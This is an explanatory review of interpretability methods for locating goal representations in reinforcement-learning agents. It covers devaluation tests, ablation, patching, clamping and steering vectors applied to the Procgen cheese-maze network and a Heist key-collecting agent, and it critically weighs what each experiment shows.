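One way to devalue food is to let the animal eat its fill. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, mice had unlimited access for an hour to either the pellets they had been earning or their usual grain, then spent five minutes with the lever. The next day they had the other food first. The mice could fill up on either food, but only the pellets devalued what the lever had provided, so comparing the two days controlled for general fullness. Another way is to make the animal associate the food with illness. The rats in *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine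 neurons* drank a sugar solution on three consecutive days, and half then received injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.

Pressing the lever produces no food during the test. If it did, the animal could learn during the test that the lever now leads to something it doesn't want, and it might press less even if it had been pressing out of habit. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a test with five minutes of unrewarded pressing followed by 25 minutes of rewarded pressing. Pressing less in the first five minutes therefore suggests that the animal's pressing is goal-directed. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports this result for mice with limited training.

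When there are two levers with different foods, researchers can summarise the result in a devaluation index, as in *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*:

index = (valued presses − devalued presses) / (valued presses + devalued presses)

A rat that presses one lever 30 times and the devalued lever 10 times scores 0.5, and a rat that presses purely out of habit scores about 0. We could apply the same formula to the maze agent's neurons, as long as their activations aren't negative. Neuron A would score 1.8/2.2, or about 0.82, and neuron B would score 0.1/3.9, or about 0.03.

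A score near zero can also mean that the devaluation failed. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that kept pressing the lever as often as before, even though the experimenters had devalued the food. But these rats made fewer visits to the food tray than other rats did, so the devaluation had worked and the pressing was a habit. An equivalent check for neuron B is whether the critic's value estimate falls when the chests are gone. If it doesn't, the network may not have registered the change.

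The macaque recordings come close to a devaluation test on single neurons. The monkeys chose between two options, each of which led to its usual second stage 70% of the time and to the other option's second stage 30%. The rewards available at each stage kept changing. In the caudate, a region deep in the brain, the value estimates of the two options flipped after a rare transition, as we would expect if the neurons combined the latest reward with knowledge of where each option usually leads. But the researchers only recorded these neurons, so the result doesn't show that the neurons controlled the monkeys' choices.

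### How the maze differs from the lever

Researchers usually test an agent with its weights fixed, so it can't learn from missing rewards as an animal could, although an agent with a memory may still adjust within an episode. They also can't change a chest's value invisibly, as an experimenter can with food. The agent only sees the maze, so researchers have to change how the maze looks. If every training maze had chests, a maze without any is unfamiliar, and neuron A's activity might fall for that reason alone.

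A less drastic change is to leave the chests in place and give the agent as many keys as there are chests. Another key is then useless, although keys and chests are both still in view. A neuron that detects scenes with both objects should stay active, while one that tracks the usefulness of another key should become less active. The test won't distinguish them if the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues never learned when it has enough keys, because a neuron for keys as a means of opening chests would then stay active too.

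Arghal and colleagues ran a behavioural test similar to devaluation, in which they removed the door from a grid but left the key, making it useless. 75% of the model's moves off the best route still went towards the key. They argue for combining such tests with probes because behaviour alone doesn't distinguish an agent's goals from its abilities. An agent that keeps failing to reach something may not be pursuing it, or may be unable to find the way.

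### Changing the neuron

None of the methods described so far shows that a neuron affects what the agent does. Bush and colleagues therefore followed probing with two more steps. They watched how the plans they had decoded formed, then altered those plans inside the network to see whether the agent would follow the new ones.

The most common intervention is ablation, in which researchers set a neuron to zero or to its average value and run the agent again. Zero can be a poor choice if the neuron's activation is normally between, say, 1.5 and 2.5, because later layers have never received a zero from it and the unfamiliar input alone may make the agent fail. Using the average avoids this problem and still removes the neuron's information about the current scene. With either value, researchers need to measure more than the number of keys collected. If the agent also stops finding its way to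 chests, the ablation has damaged its general abilities.

They also need controls, because disabling almost any part of a network might have some effect. The usual control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer. If researchers shift activations instead of removing them, the shifts should match in size relative to each neuron's range, since a change of 1.8 is large for a neuron that ranges from 0 to 2 but trivial for one that ranges from 0 to 100. Gilg and colleagues also steered with a random direction of the same magnitude as their own, and it had no effect on the model's choices.

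The random neurons also help show how unusual a result is. Suppose 2 of 200 random neurons reduce key collecting at least as much as neuron A does. Counting A itself, that is 3 of 201 neurons, or about 1.5%, so A's effect is unlikely to be typical of the layer.

But random neurons can be too weak a comparison, since most of them may matter very little. Xu and colleagues therefore added more demanding controls. One was a set of neurons chosen by Wanda, an existing method for ranking parts of a network by importance. In one layer, ablating these reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 27 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for random neurons. Another control used neurons from a probe trained in the same way to predict the next word, an unrelated task. They also tested the model on factual questions to see whether their ablation left other abilities intact. They still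 call their evidence preliminary.

Resampling, also called patching, replaces a neuron's activation with the one it has on another input. To test neuron A, a researcher could run the network on a maze with keys but no chests and save A's activation of 0.2. The researcher would then add chests to the maze, run the network again, and replace A's activation of 2.0 with the saved 0.2. If the policy uses A as a signal that keys are useful, the agent should now stop seeking keys, even though it could still use them. Putting 2.0 into the maze without chests should have the opposite effect and make the agent collect useless keys. The neuron normally produces both values, so this test is less disruptive than setting it to zero. Later layers may still receive an unusual combination of activations, because all the other neurons are responding to a different maze.

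If the first swap has no effect, A may still matter, because other neurons could carry the same signal and the agent would keep using those. Researchers can check this by swapping several candidates at once and comparing the effect with that of swapping control groups of the same size.

Clamping means holding a neuron at a chosen value throughout an episode. Researchers can try a range of values to see whether the effect is gradual, for instance whether the agent makes longer detours for keys as the value goes up.

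The researcher could start by clamping neuron B at 0 in mazes with keys. If the agent collects keys as usual, and clamping similar neurons along with B makes no difference, then B does not drive it towards them. If the agent ignores the keys, it may have lost either its tendency to pursue them or its ability to see them. If a probe on later layers can still find the keys' positions as accurately as before, the agent has probably lost the tendency to pursue them.

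The researcher can also raise B. If B belongs to a channel that maps the maze, the researcher can raise that channel's neuron for an empty square. If the agent then walks there as if to pick up a key, it apparently sees a key that isn't there. But if raising B never sends the agent to empty squares and only makes it go further out of its way for real keys, B seems to set how much the agent wants keys.

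Some networks may not separate seeing keys from wanting them. If the channel that maps the keys also attracts the agent to them, lowering it would both hide the keys from the agent and remove the attraction. No further test could then assign the channel's activations to just one of these roles.

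## Does a maze-solving network have neurons for its target?

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran several of these tests on a trained agent, a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels that track the cheese's position, and they could often send the mouse somewhere else by overwriting a single activation in one of them.

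The network is one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues trained to study goal misgeneralization. It has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 convolutional layers, which produce channels. Its input is a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze, and it has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right.

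In the test mazes, the cheese can be anywhere. Sometimes the mouse goes to it, sometimes it heads for the top right corner instead, and in some mazes it reaches neither. In training, heading for the corner helped, but the mouse still had to find the right square there. One of the other networks didn't need to search, because its cheese was always in the corner square during training. Turner (2023) reports in *Maze-solving agents* that this network never goes out of its way for cheese.

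### Cheese or corner?

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path from the start to any square. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected about 5,000 such mazes and tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their formula used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. It was right in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese.

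The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was longer. The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a surprising factor, because a mouse that cared only about getting the cheese quickly would respond to the number of steps instead. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the straight-line distance and the number of steps are strongly correlated (0.89), and dropping the straight-line distance lowers the formula's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When Mini and colleagues fitted the same formula to 13 of the networks, a longer straight-line distance lowered the predicted chance of the mouse reaching the cheese in nine, had no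 effect in three and raised it in one. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it.

An agent that switches between two goals could produce this pattern, and so could a network in which the cheese and the corner each attract the mouse with a strength that depends on the layout. The researchers looked at the activations to find out more.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

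The team chose a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 by 16 neurons each, or 32,768 activations in total. In an earlier blog post with the same title (2023), they describe how Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When they moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found eleven such channels by eye.

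The result of such a search depends on where one looks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) visualized two layers of a network from the same family and found channels that responded near the mouse, but none that responded specifically to the cheese.

Mini and colleagues tested their eleven channels by replacing the channels' activations with activations from other mazes. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if all the walls are different. Otherwise, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved to its position in the other maze.

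Across 200 mazes, replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases. Using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. So these channels affect the decision mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry something else that affects it.

A second test gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers measured how much the probabilities of the mouse's moves changed on average over all the free squares, and repeated the swap with eleven randomly chosen channels:

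| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing those channels had a larger effect than replacing random ones, when it should have had almost no effect. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves. They also note that the average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares.

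### Moving the target

Each activation in channel 55 corresponds to a region of the maze, so the researchers could test whether the channel sets the mouse's destination. They picked a place without cheese and set the activation for that region to +5.5. The mouse often walked there and ignored the real cheese, so the edit had changed its destination without destroying its ability to navigate.

This is much like overwriting an explicit goal variable, but the control was only partial. Places far from the route between the start and the top right corner were harder to target. In a comment on the blog post, a team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time, but to the bottom right only about 14%. The researchers chose the value 5.5 by trying a range of values on one maze. It is roughly nine times channel 55's normal value at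 the cheese, which is about 0.6.

For the paper, the team measured this more carefully. They removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated a path probability:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the correct move at each of the t steps on the direct path to the target. Taking the root turns their product into a kind of average per step, so near and distant squares can be compared. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

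The difference is larger than it looks because it applies at every step. At a steady probability of 0.647 per step, the mouse would have a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step path without deviating. At 0.695, the chance would be 2.6%. The mouse would reach the target more often than that, since it can stand still or step back and then carry on.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that they missed other parts of the network that also track the cheese. They are probably right, but part of the gap could arise because one artificially high activation is a poor imitation of the natural pattern that real cheese produces in each channel.

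The eleven channels also differ in their effects. Editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Setting all of channel 55 to zero made the mouse only slightly less inclined to seek cheese, as expected if other channels carry the same information.

### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

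The team's other method changes all 32,768 activations in the layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times. The difference between the two sets of activations, a, is the cheese vector:

v_cheese = a(maze with cheese) − a(same maze without cheese)

They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze:

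a′ = a + α × v_cheese

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector. While the mouse is at the start, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese, but the same vector still works when the mouse is elsewhere and the activations are different. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, the median probability of a move towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's moves incoherent, so disturbing the layer doesn't by itself explain the effect.

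Adding the vector with α set to +1 had almost no effect. If the vector represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more.

The second vector came from an observation by Grietzer. Many mazes have no open path to the extreme top right of the grid, and the mouse is more attracted to that corner when there is one. Turner therefore opened such a path in a maze and compared the activations:

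v_corner = a(maze with a path to the corner) − a(original maze)

(The main text of the paper has this subtraction the other way round, but its appendix and Turner's post agree on this order.)

Adding this vector in the original mazes made the mouse more likely to head for the top right. This time it was subtraction that didn't work, as the mouse was no less likely to go there. Turner comments, "I wish I knew why."

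| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Almost none | The mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top right corner | The mouse heads for the corner more often | Almost none |

When the researchers combined the two operations that work, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Strengthening the corner vector increases its effect only up to a point. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the full vector had a strong one, but adding 20 times the vector ruined the mouse's moves.

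Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on all of those that ever went out of their way for cheese, although less cleanly on some.

### Seeing cheese or wanting it?

To explain the first asymmetry, Grietzer proposed that subtracting the cheese vector may stop the network from detecting cheese at a particular place. Adding the vector would then signal cheese where the network already detects some, which should change little.

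This explanation predicts that a cheese vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The researchers found that it does transfer, as long as the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. The explanation also predicts that subtracting the vector will have the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. In two of the mazes they show, the mouse's moves were practically identical either way, but in a third they differed. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to work mostly, but not entirely, by making the mouse blind to the cheese.

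The same idea might explain the second asymmetry. If the corner vector signals an open path to the corner, adding it would make the network respond as if there were a path where there is none. Subtracting it would change little in a maze without such a path, because there would be no signal to remove. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the vector raises the priority of going to the corner, but then subtracting it should lower that priority. Subtracting the vector in mazes that do have an open path would be a simple test of the path explanation.

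The edits to channel 55 can be interpreted similarly: if the mouse walks to an empty square when an activation is high, it may simply be registering cheese there. A reader of the blog post asked why the team called the channel part of the mouse's motivation when it could just encode a belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the network that draws the mouse towards a target, where the target follows the cheese. Under that definition, changing where the mouse takes the cheese to be is one way to change its motivation. They added that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

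On that definition, the researchers found part of the motivation. But a channel that only detects cheese would also meet the definition, so it doesn't settle whether the network separates detecting cheese from pursuing it. The resampling examples suggest that the channels indicate where the cheese is, and that later parts of the network affect whether the mouse goes there. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, much as it often ignores real cheese far from that corner.

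The reader also said the difference matters in practice because changing the beliefs of an agent that can make complicated plans is not a reliable way to control what it does. The outcome depends on how the new belief fits into the agent's plans. The team agreed, and said they were more interested in understanding how motivation is structured than in using such edits to control very capable systems.

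An apparent preference can also depend on perception. When maze agents have to choose between an object with the colour of their training goal and one with its shape, they seem to prefer colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to find out why. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour component of the image, and that the choice of component was arbitrary. The agents in Brown and Young's experiment tended to rely more on shape than on colour, so not all maze agents prefer colour.

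### Why subtraction can miss a preference

There is a more general reason to expect vectors like these to capture perception. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained small networks to reach a goal across a grid by either an upper or a lower route. The networks took the upper route with probability 0.43. To make them prefer it, the researchers averaged the activations from successful runs along the upper route, subtracted the corresponding average for the lower route, and added the difference to the networks' activations. The probability of taking the upper route was then 0.41, so the edit failed.

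The networks had no memory, and the scene at the fork is the same in both kinds of run, so the activations there are identical and their difference is zero. The only differences come from squares further along, after the network has chosen. The resulting vector reflects where the agent is on each route and has little to do with why it went that way.

If a mouse sees the same two objects in the same scene each time, and sometimes goes for one and sometimes for the other, comparing its activations before the choice can't reveal a preference. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it compares two mazes that look different, one with cheese and one without. For the same reason, it probably mostly represents whether cheese is present.

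Poupart and colleagues' alternative starts from the agent's moves. They score a set of runs according to the preference they want to create. For every move in those runs, they then calculate how the activations would have to change to make that move more likely. They average these changes, giving more weight to moves that led to better scores:

v = average of (return − baseline) × ∇ₕ log π(move | scene)

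Here π is the probability the policy gives to the move, ∇ₕ gives the direction of change in the activations h that increases log π most steeply, and the baseline is a typical return. Moves that led to below-average returns therefore count in the opposite direction. Adding a suitable multiple of v raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82. The method could also raise the probability of the lower route, from 0.57 to 0.83.

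Unlike the cheese and corner vectors, this method could shift the choice in both directions. But it finds whatever change in activations produces the desired behaviour, and the network may not normally use that change to represent a preference. Poupart and colleagues themselves warn that an effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the vector means.

### From a target to a move

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a blog post about the same network, examines the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the mouse's choice of move than the activations halfway through the network. The post compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 was very active in the first maze and nearly inactive in the second.

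In mazes with the cheese near the top right, as in training, this channel was highly active almost only when the path to the cheese led up. With the cheese elsewhere, the channel was often just as active when the path up led only to the top-right corner. The mouse still went up at about 95% of the decision squares where the channel was highly active, but this usually took it away from the cheese.

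Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel affects the mouse's moves, but not that the edit made the mouse want cheese more. Going up is rarely useful when the cheese is at the bottom, so anything that discouraged the mouse from going up might have helped. Channel 121 seems to represent a direction to move in, and the network's tendency to seek the corner may consist partly of channels like this one becoming active in the wrong mazes.

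### Could the corner be a means to the cheese?

The agent is rewarded for reaching the cheese, so the eleven channels track the rewarded object itself. Even if some of them represented wanting cheese, that would not be an instrumental goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the work to an agent that has to collect keys, where steering vectors like the cheese vector were much less effective.

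In the cheese maze, the corner is the closest thing to an instrumental goal. Reaching it earned no reward in training, but it brought the mouse near the cheese. Trim and Grayston considered whether the corner might be a subgoal after they saw the mouse head towards it and away from the cheese. If so, the mouse should turn towards the cheese once it reaches the corner. They tested this in one maze, with the mouse in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left. The most likely move was down, at about 51%, while the moves to the left, which led towards the cheese, totalled less than 10%.

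They also removed the cheese from a maze, so going to the corner could no longer help the mouse get it. The mouse still favoured moving up, with a probability of more than 80%. Both results count against the idea that the mouse uses the corner as a step towards the cheese, but each comes from a single maze. The second result is also as ambiguous as the result of removing the chests from the keys maze, because the mouse might treat the corner as a place to find cheese without having learned to check whether there is any.

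## What happens inside a network that must collect keys before its reward?

Heist, another game in the Procgen suite, is a closer test of instrumental goals than the cheese maze. The agent has to steal a gem in a maze, where up to three coloured locks block its path. As Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each lock needs a key of its own colour, and the keys are scattered around the maze. The locks always come in the order blue, green, red. According to *EnvGen* (2024), the agent scores only for stealing the gem, so keys are useful only for reaching it.

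For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, researchers trained a small network on Heist and studied how it chooses its next target. The network had five convolutional layers instead of the usual 15. It failed to learn the game from a fixed set of a few hundred levels, so they gave it an unlimited supply. After about 800 million steps, its average reward was 9.99 out of 10.

That is a good result for a game in which the reward comes so late. When Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on a single difficult Heist level, it had received no reward after 200 million steps, because random moves almost never lead to the gem. Training on varied levels probably helps because some have no locks. An agent can stumble on the gem in those, and the critic can then begin to pass credit back to the keys in harder levels. Even so, *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning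 via Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that the standard training algorithm scored only 29.6 on Heist, and 71.0 with an added method for learning sequences of achievements.

Standard Procgen agents have no memory and see one picture at a time. In Heist, one picture is enough to work out the next target, because it shows the remaining keys and locks and, in the top right corner, the keys the agent is carrying.

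### The blue key first, needed or not

The Cape Town researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks. They put a blue key, a green key, a red key and the gem at the ends of the arms, one in each, and shuffled them between trials. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

This is much like removing the chests from the keys-and-chests maze, and the result is ambiguous in the same way. In training, a blue key always came with a blue lock, so the agent had no reason to learn to check for the lock.

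The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested usually left a useless key alone. They suspect that when it did go for the key, it was because it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The Heist agent was not trained on text, so its preference for blue must come from its training levels.

### Four objects, the same channels

To see how the network represents each object, the researchers placed the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze and let it walk to an object at the end of one arm. At every step they took four versions of the picture, differing only in whether the object was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. They ran the network on all four and averaged each channel's activations over the whole maze.

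The researchers found no channels that responded to only one object. The channels that distinguished the objects best were active for all four, at a different level for each. As the agent walked, the average activations for the four objects rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.956 in one of the later convolutional layers (conv3a) and 0.931 in the last one (conv4a). The researchers conclude that the network reuses the same channels for every object and represents which object it is by how strongly they activate.

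The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. The four pictures share the same walls and moving agent, so much of each channel's activity should be the same whatever the object is. Suppose a channel responds only to the agent's position and to blue keys. Over three steps, its average activity might be 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 with a green key in the maze, and 1.4, 1.6 and 1.9 with a blue one. The correlation between the two series is 1, even though the channel responds to blue keys and not green ones. A high correlation shows that the object adds a roughly constant amount to the average, as one would expect from an object that stays in one place.

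The different levels for the four objects are better evidence of sharing, but they may only reflect the objects' different colours. A filter tuned to blue will typically respond a little to green and less to yellow. The T-shaped maze contained only one object at a time, so that object was always the target. The experiment therefore can't show whether a channel's level depends on what the object looks like or on the agent's intention to get it.

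### Adding the same number to every neuron

If the strength of the activations determines the target, shifting them all should change it. The researchers tested this in the cross maze by adding one number, c, to every neuron in a layer:

a′ = a + c

They tried a range of values for c in several layers. These were among the results:

| Layer | Offset | Object collected first |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
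| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

The result for the green key is remarkable for such a crude edit. The agent still found its way through the maze, although it more often collected nothing when the offset was very large. The researchers had also tried steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues used on the mouse, but these gave much less control. The researchers chose the offset of +4.8 after trying many values, which inflates the 94% figure somewhat, but 94% is far too high to be luck.

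Steering the agent to the red key first was harder. The researchers suggest that the agent has learned most strongly not to start with red, since that key always comes last. If levels with fewer locks leave out the later colours, red is also the key the agent has seen least. Steering it to the gem first was harder still in most layers. An offset in conv4a did this at most 3% of the time, but one in the first layer, conv1a, did it 50% of the time. The researchers think an edit that early takes effect before the network has combined the information that makes it prefer the usual order.

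A little arithmetic shows how a single number can have such a specific effect. A neuron in the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the edited activations go straight into that sum, it becomes

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ + c) = Σ wᵢaᵢ + c × Σ wᵢ

The offset therefore changes each neuron in the next layer by c times the sum of its weights. With c at 4.8, a neuron with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 goes up by 4.8, one with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 doesn't change, and one with weights of −0.5 and −0.5 goes down by 4.8. The uniform offset thus produces a pattern of changes in the next layer, which may not be a pattern the network uses to choose between keys. A useful control would be to add 4.8 to a random half of the channels and subtract it from the other half. If some of these random patterns also sent the agent to the green key, the effect would not be specific to the uniform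 offset.

The researchers think the offset makes the network respond as if the game were further along. They noticed that average activations in many channels are strongly negative at the start of an episode and jump each time the agent collects something. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. If three keys contributed equally to that rise of 11.8, each would add about 3.9, so an offset of +4.8 is roughly one key's worth. The agent goes for the green key next, as it should if it already has the blue one.

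This works less well for red. In conv4a, a negative offset sent the agent to the red key, although a larger positive offset should have done so by imitating a still later stage. In conv2a, a positive offset sent it there. The researchers are uncertain why, and they say it is hard to predict which offset will produce which target. They also caution that the offset may not act through the network's usual mechanism.

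### Places the agent still has to visit

The negative activations followed the maze's corridors and covered the places the agent had yet to visit. Once the agent collected an object, the activations around it went from strongly negative to nearly zero. The researchers call this spatial gating.

To test whether the agent relies on this map, they went back to the cross maze and held the activations at zero in three of the four arms. They didn't change the walls, so the agent could still walk anywhere. It went to the arm they had left alone every time, for example to fetch the green key instead of the blue one. Zero is within the normal range for these neurons, so this edit is more natural than most of the others they tried.

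They describe the mechanism in two ways that don't fit together well. They say that negative activations mark regions of interest, but also that these activations suppress objectives the agent should leave until later, with the suppression lifting as it completes each one. The agent's behavior supports the first description. It stayed away from an arm whose activations were set to zero, whereas lifting a suppression should have made it more likely to go there. The later layers presumably treat such an arm as one where there is nothing left to do.

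The negative values themselves may not matter, because many image-processing networks turn negative activations into zeros before the next layer uses them. If this network does so after the point where the researchers measured, its later layers can't distinguish a neuron at −12 from one at −1. The clamping would then have worked by removing any positive activations in the three arms. Clamping only the negative neurons, and then only the positive ones, would settle whether the negative values matter.

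The researchers also tested whether the clamping acts on objects or on places. They shuffled the objects among the arms and found that the agent avoided a clamped arm whatever was in it. By dropping channels from the clamp one at a time, they found that clamping just 13 of the layer's 32 channels still kept the agent out every time. Leaving out a single one of these 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%. Dropping the channels in a different order might have led to a different set, and clamping only the other 19 would show whether those can also keep the agent out.

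So this edit can redirect the agent, but it doesn't change its preference for blue keys. To steer the agent toward green keys this way, someone would have to find the green key in every new maze and clamp everywhere else.

The edit may also hide the objects from the agent, as subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese from the mouse. A probe on a later layer could check whether the network still represents a blue key under clamping.

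Similarly, the activations that clear when the agent collects a key may only reflect the key's presence, since the key disappears from the maze at that moment. If the map shows what the agent still needs, the area around a blue key should also clear when someone removes the blue lock but leaves the key in place.

### What the probes could read

The researchers trained linear probes on each layer to predict the agent's current target and the direction it should move in. The last three layers in the table are fully connected, so each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer instead of one patch of the picture.

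| Layer | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

They interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a move, losing information about the target. This would explain why editing the convolutional layers can change the agent's destination without impairing its ability to get there. The trend in direction is not very clean, however, since conv3a did slightly better than fc1 and much better than conv4a.

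The probe's 99.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of a goal representation than it seems, because the agent's target is nearly always obvious from the picture. The target is the blue key if there is one in the maze, otherwise the green key if there is one, and so on. A probe could score very well just by picking up which objects are left, which the network has to detect anyway.

The researchers' summary of the thesis reports no input baseline, which would help here as it did in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. In Heist, a linear probe trained on the pixels might predict the next target quite well, because the display of collected keys is always in the same corner. In a level with three locks, an empty corner means that the blue key is next, and each key that appears there rules out a target. The probe would struggle to find keys in the maze itself, since they can be anywhere and the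 colours of the walls and background vary from level to level. Until someone trains such a probe, we can't know how much of the 99.3% depends on the network's processing rather than on information a linear probe could read directly from the pixels.

The cross maze allows a harder test of the probe without new training. In about 7% of trials, the agent did not collect the blue key first, even though the maze contained one. A probe that only detects which objects are present would still predict the blue key in these trials. If the probe instead predicted the object the agent was about to fetch, it would be detecting something closer to the agent's choice.

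The probes' failures at both ends of the network are puzzling. In conv1a, the probe on the whole layer did no better than guessing, even though the researchers found single channels there that identified an object with more than 90% accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. They suggest that the first layer detects objects in separate channels, which the next layer combines into a form that a linear probe can read.

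However, a linear probe can combine separate channels, and it could match the best single channel by giving all the others a weight of zero. If it does far worse, it may have had too many inputs for its training data and fit accidental patterns, or the single channels may have had an easier task. Deciding whether the target is the blue key is a yes-or-no question, and if the answer is yes in a quarter of the scenes, always answering no is right 75% of the time.

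The low probe score for fc3 is also odd. The researchers describe fc3 as the stage where the network compresses its information into move probabilities and a value estimate. Since this agent almost always succeeds, the right direction should be easy to read there. A low score from these probes is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks the information.

The single channels in conv1a also qualify the claim that the network has no key neurons. It seems to have some in this first layer, where a filter only has to match a colour. These neurons may well detect keys, but they are unlikely to represent the goal of collecting them, because the first layer responds to small patches of the picture and can't relate a key in one corner of the maze to a lock in another.

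### Could the keys be hidden in overlapping features?

A network might represent each key separately but spread the representation over many channels, through superposition. To test this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer has channels. They trained five for each layer to check that the results were stable. If the network had separate features for the blue, green and red keys, the autoencoders should have separated them. But the autoencoders' features behaved much like the original channels, responding to several objects at different strengths.

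The autoencoders reproduced the activations almost perfectly. When the researchers ran the agent on the reconstructed activations, it kept 99.6% of its performance with conv4a and 102% with conv3a. But these figures only measure how accurate the reconstructions are, and the autoencoders may have simply copied the channels. An autoencoder whose features can't be negative needs only two features per channel to copy a layer exactly, one for positive values and one for negative values, and these had four per channel. Unless the penalty on using many features was strong enough to prevent copying, we would expect to find the same pattern in the features as in the channels, whether or not the keys have separate representations.

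The probes also give a reason for doubt, because a linear probe could identify the target from conv3a with 99.3% accuracy. That layer must therefore contain combinations of activations that distinguish the targets, even though the autoencoders didn't give each combination its own feature. It is safer to conclude that no single channel in these layers is reserved for one key.

The researchers then edited single channels and single autoencoder features. In a forked maze with an object at the end of each branch, they set one activation at one location to a chosen value and recorded which object the agent went for. Different values of the same channel or feature could send the agent to different objects. The researchers take this as further evidence that the strength of an activation specifies the object.

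But most of the successful values were well above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The network almost never produces such values itself, so these edits show what it can be made to do but not how it normally chooses a key. Mini and colleagues' first edits to channel 55 have the same weakness.

The mouse's network, however, had eleven channels that follow the cheese, while the Heist network seems to share its channels among four objects. The Cape Town researchers suggest that a network represents goals differently when it has several. That may be right, but the Heist network is also smaller, with a third as many convolutional layers and 32 channels in the layer they studied most, against 128 in the mouse's. A smaller network is more likely to reuse its channels even if it has only one goal. Training the small network on Heist levels with a gem and no keys would separate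 the two explanations. If it developed channels that follow the gem, the number of goals would be the more likely cause.

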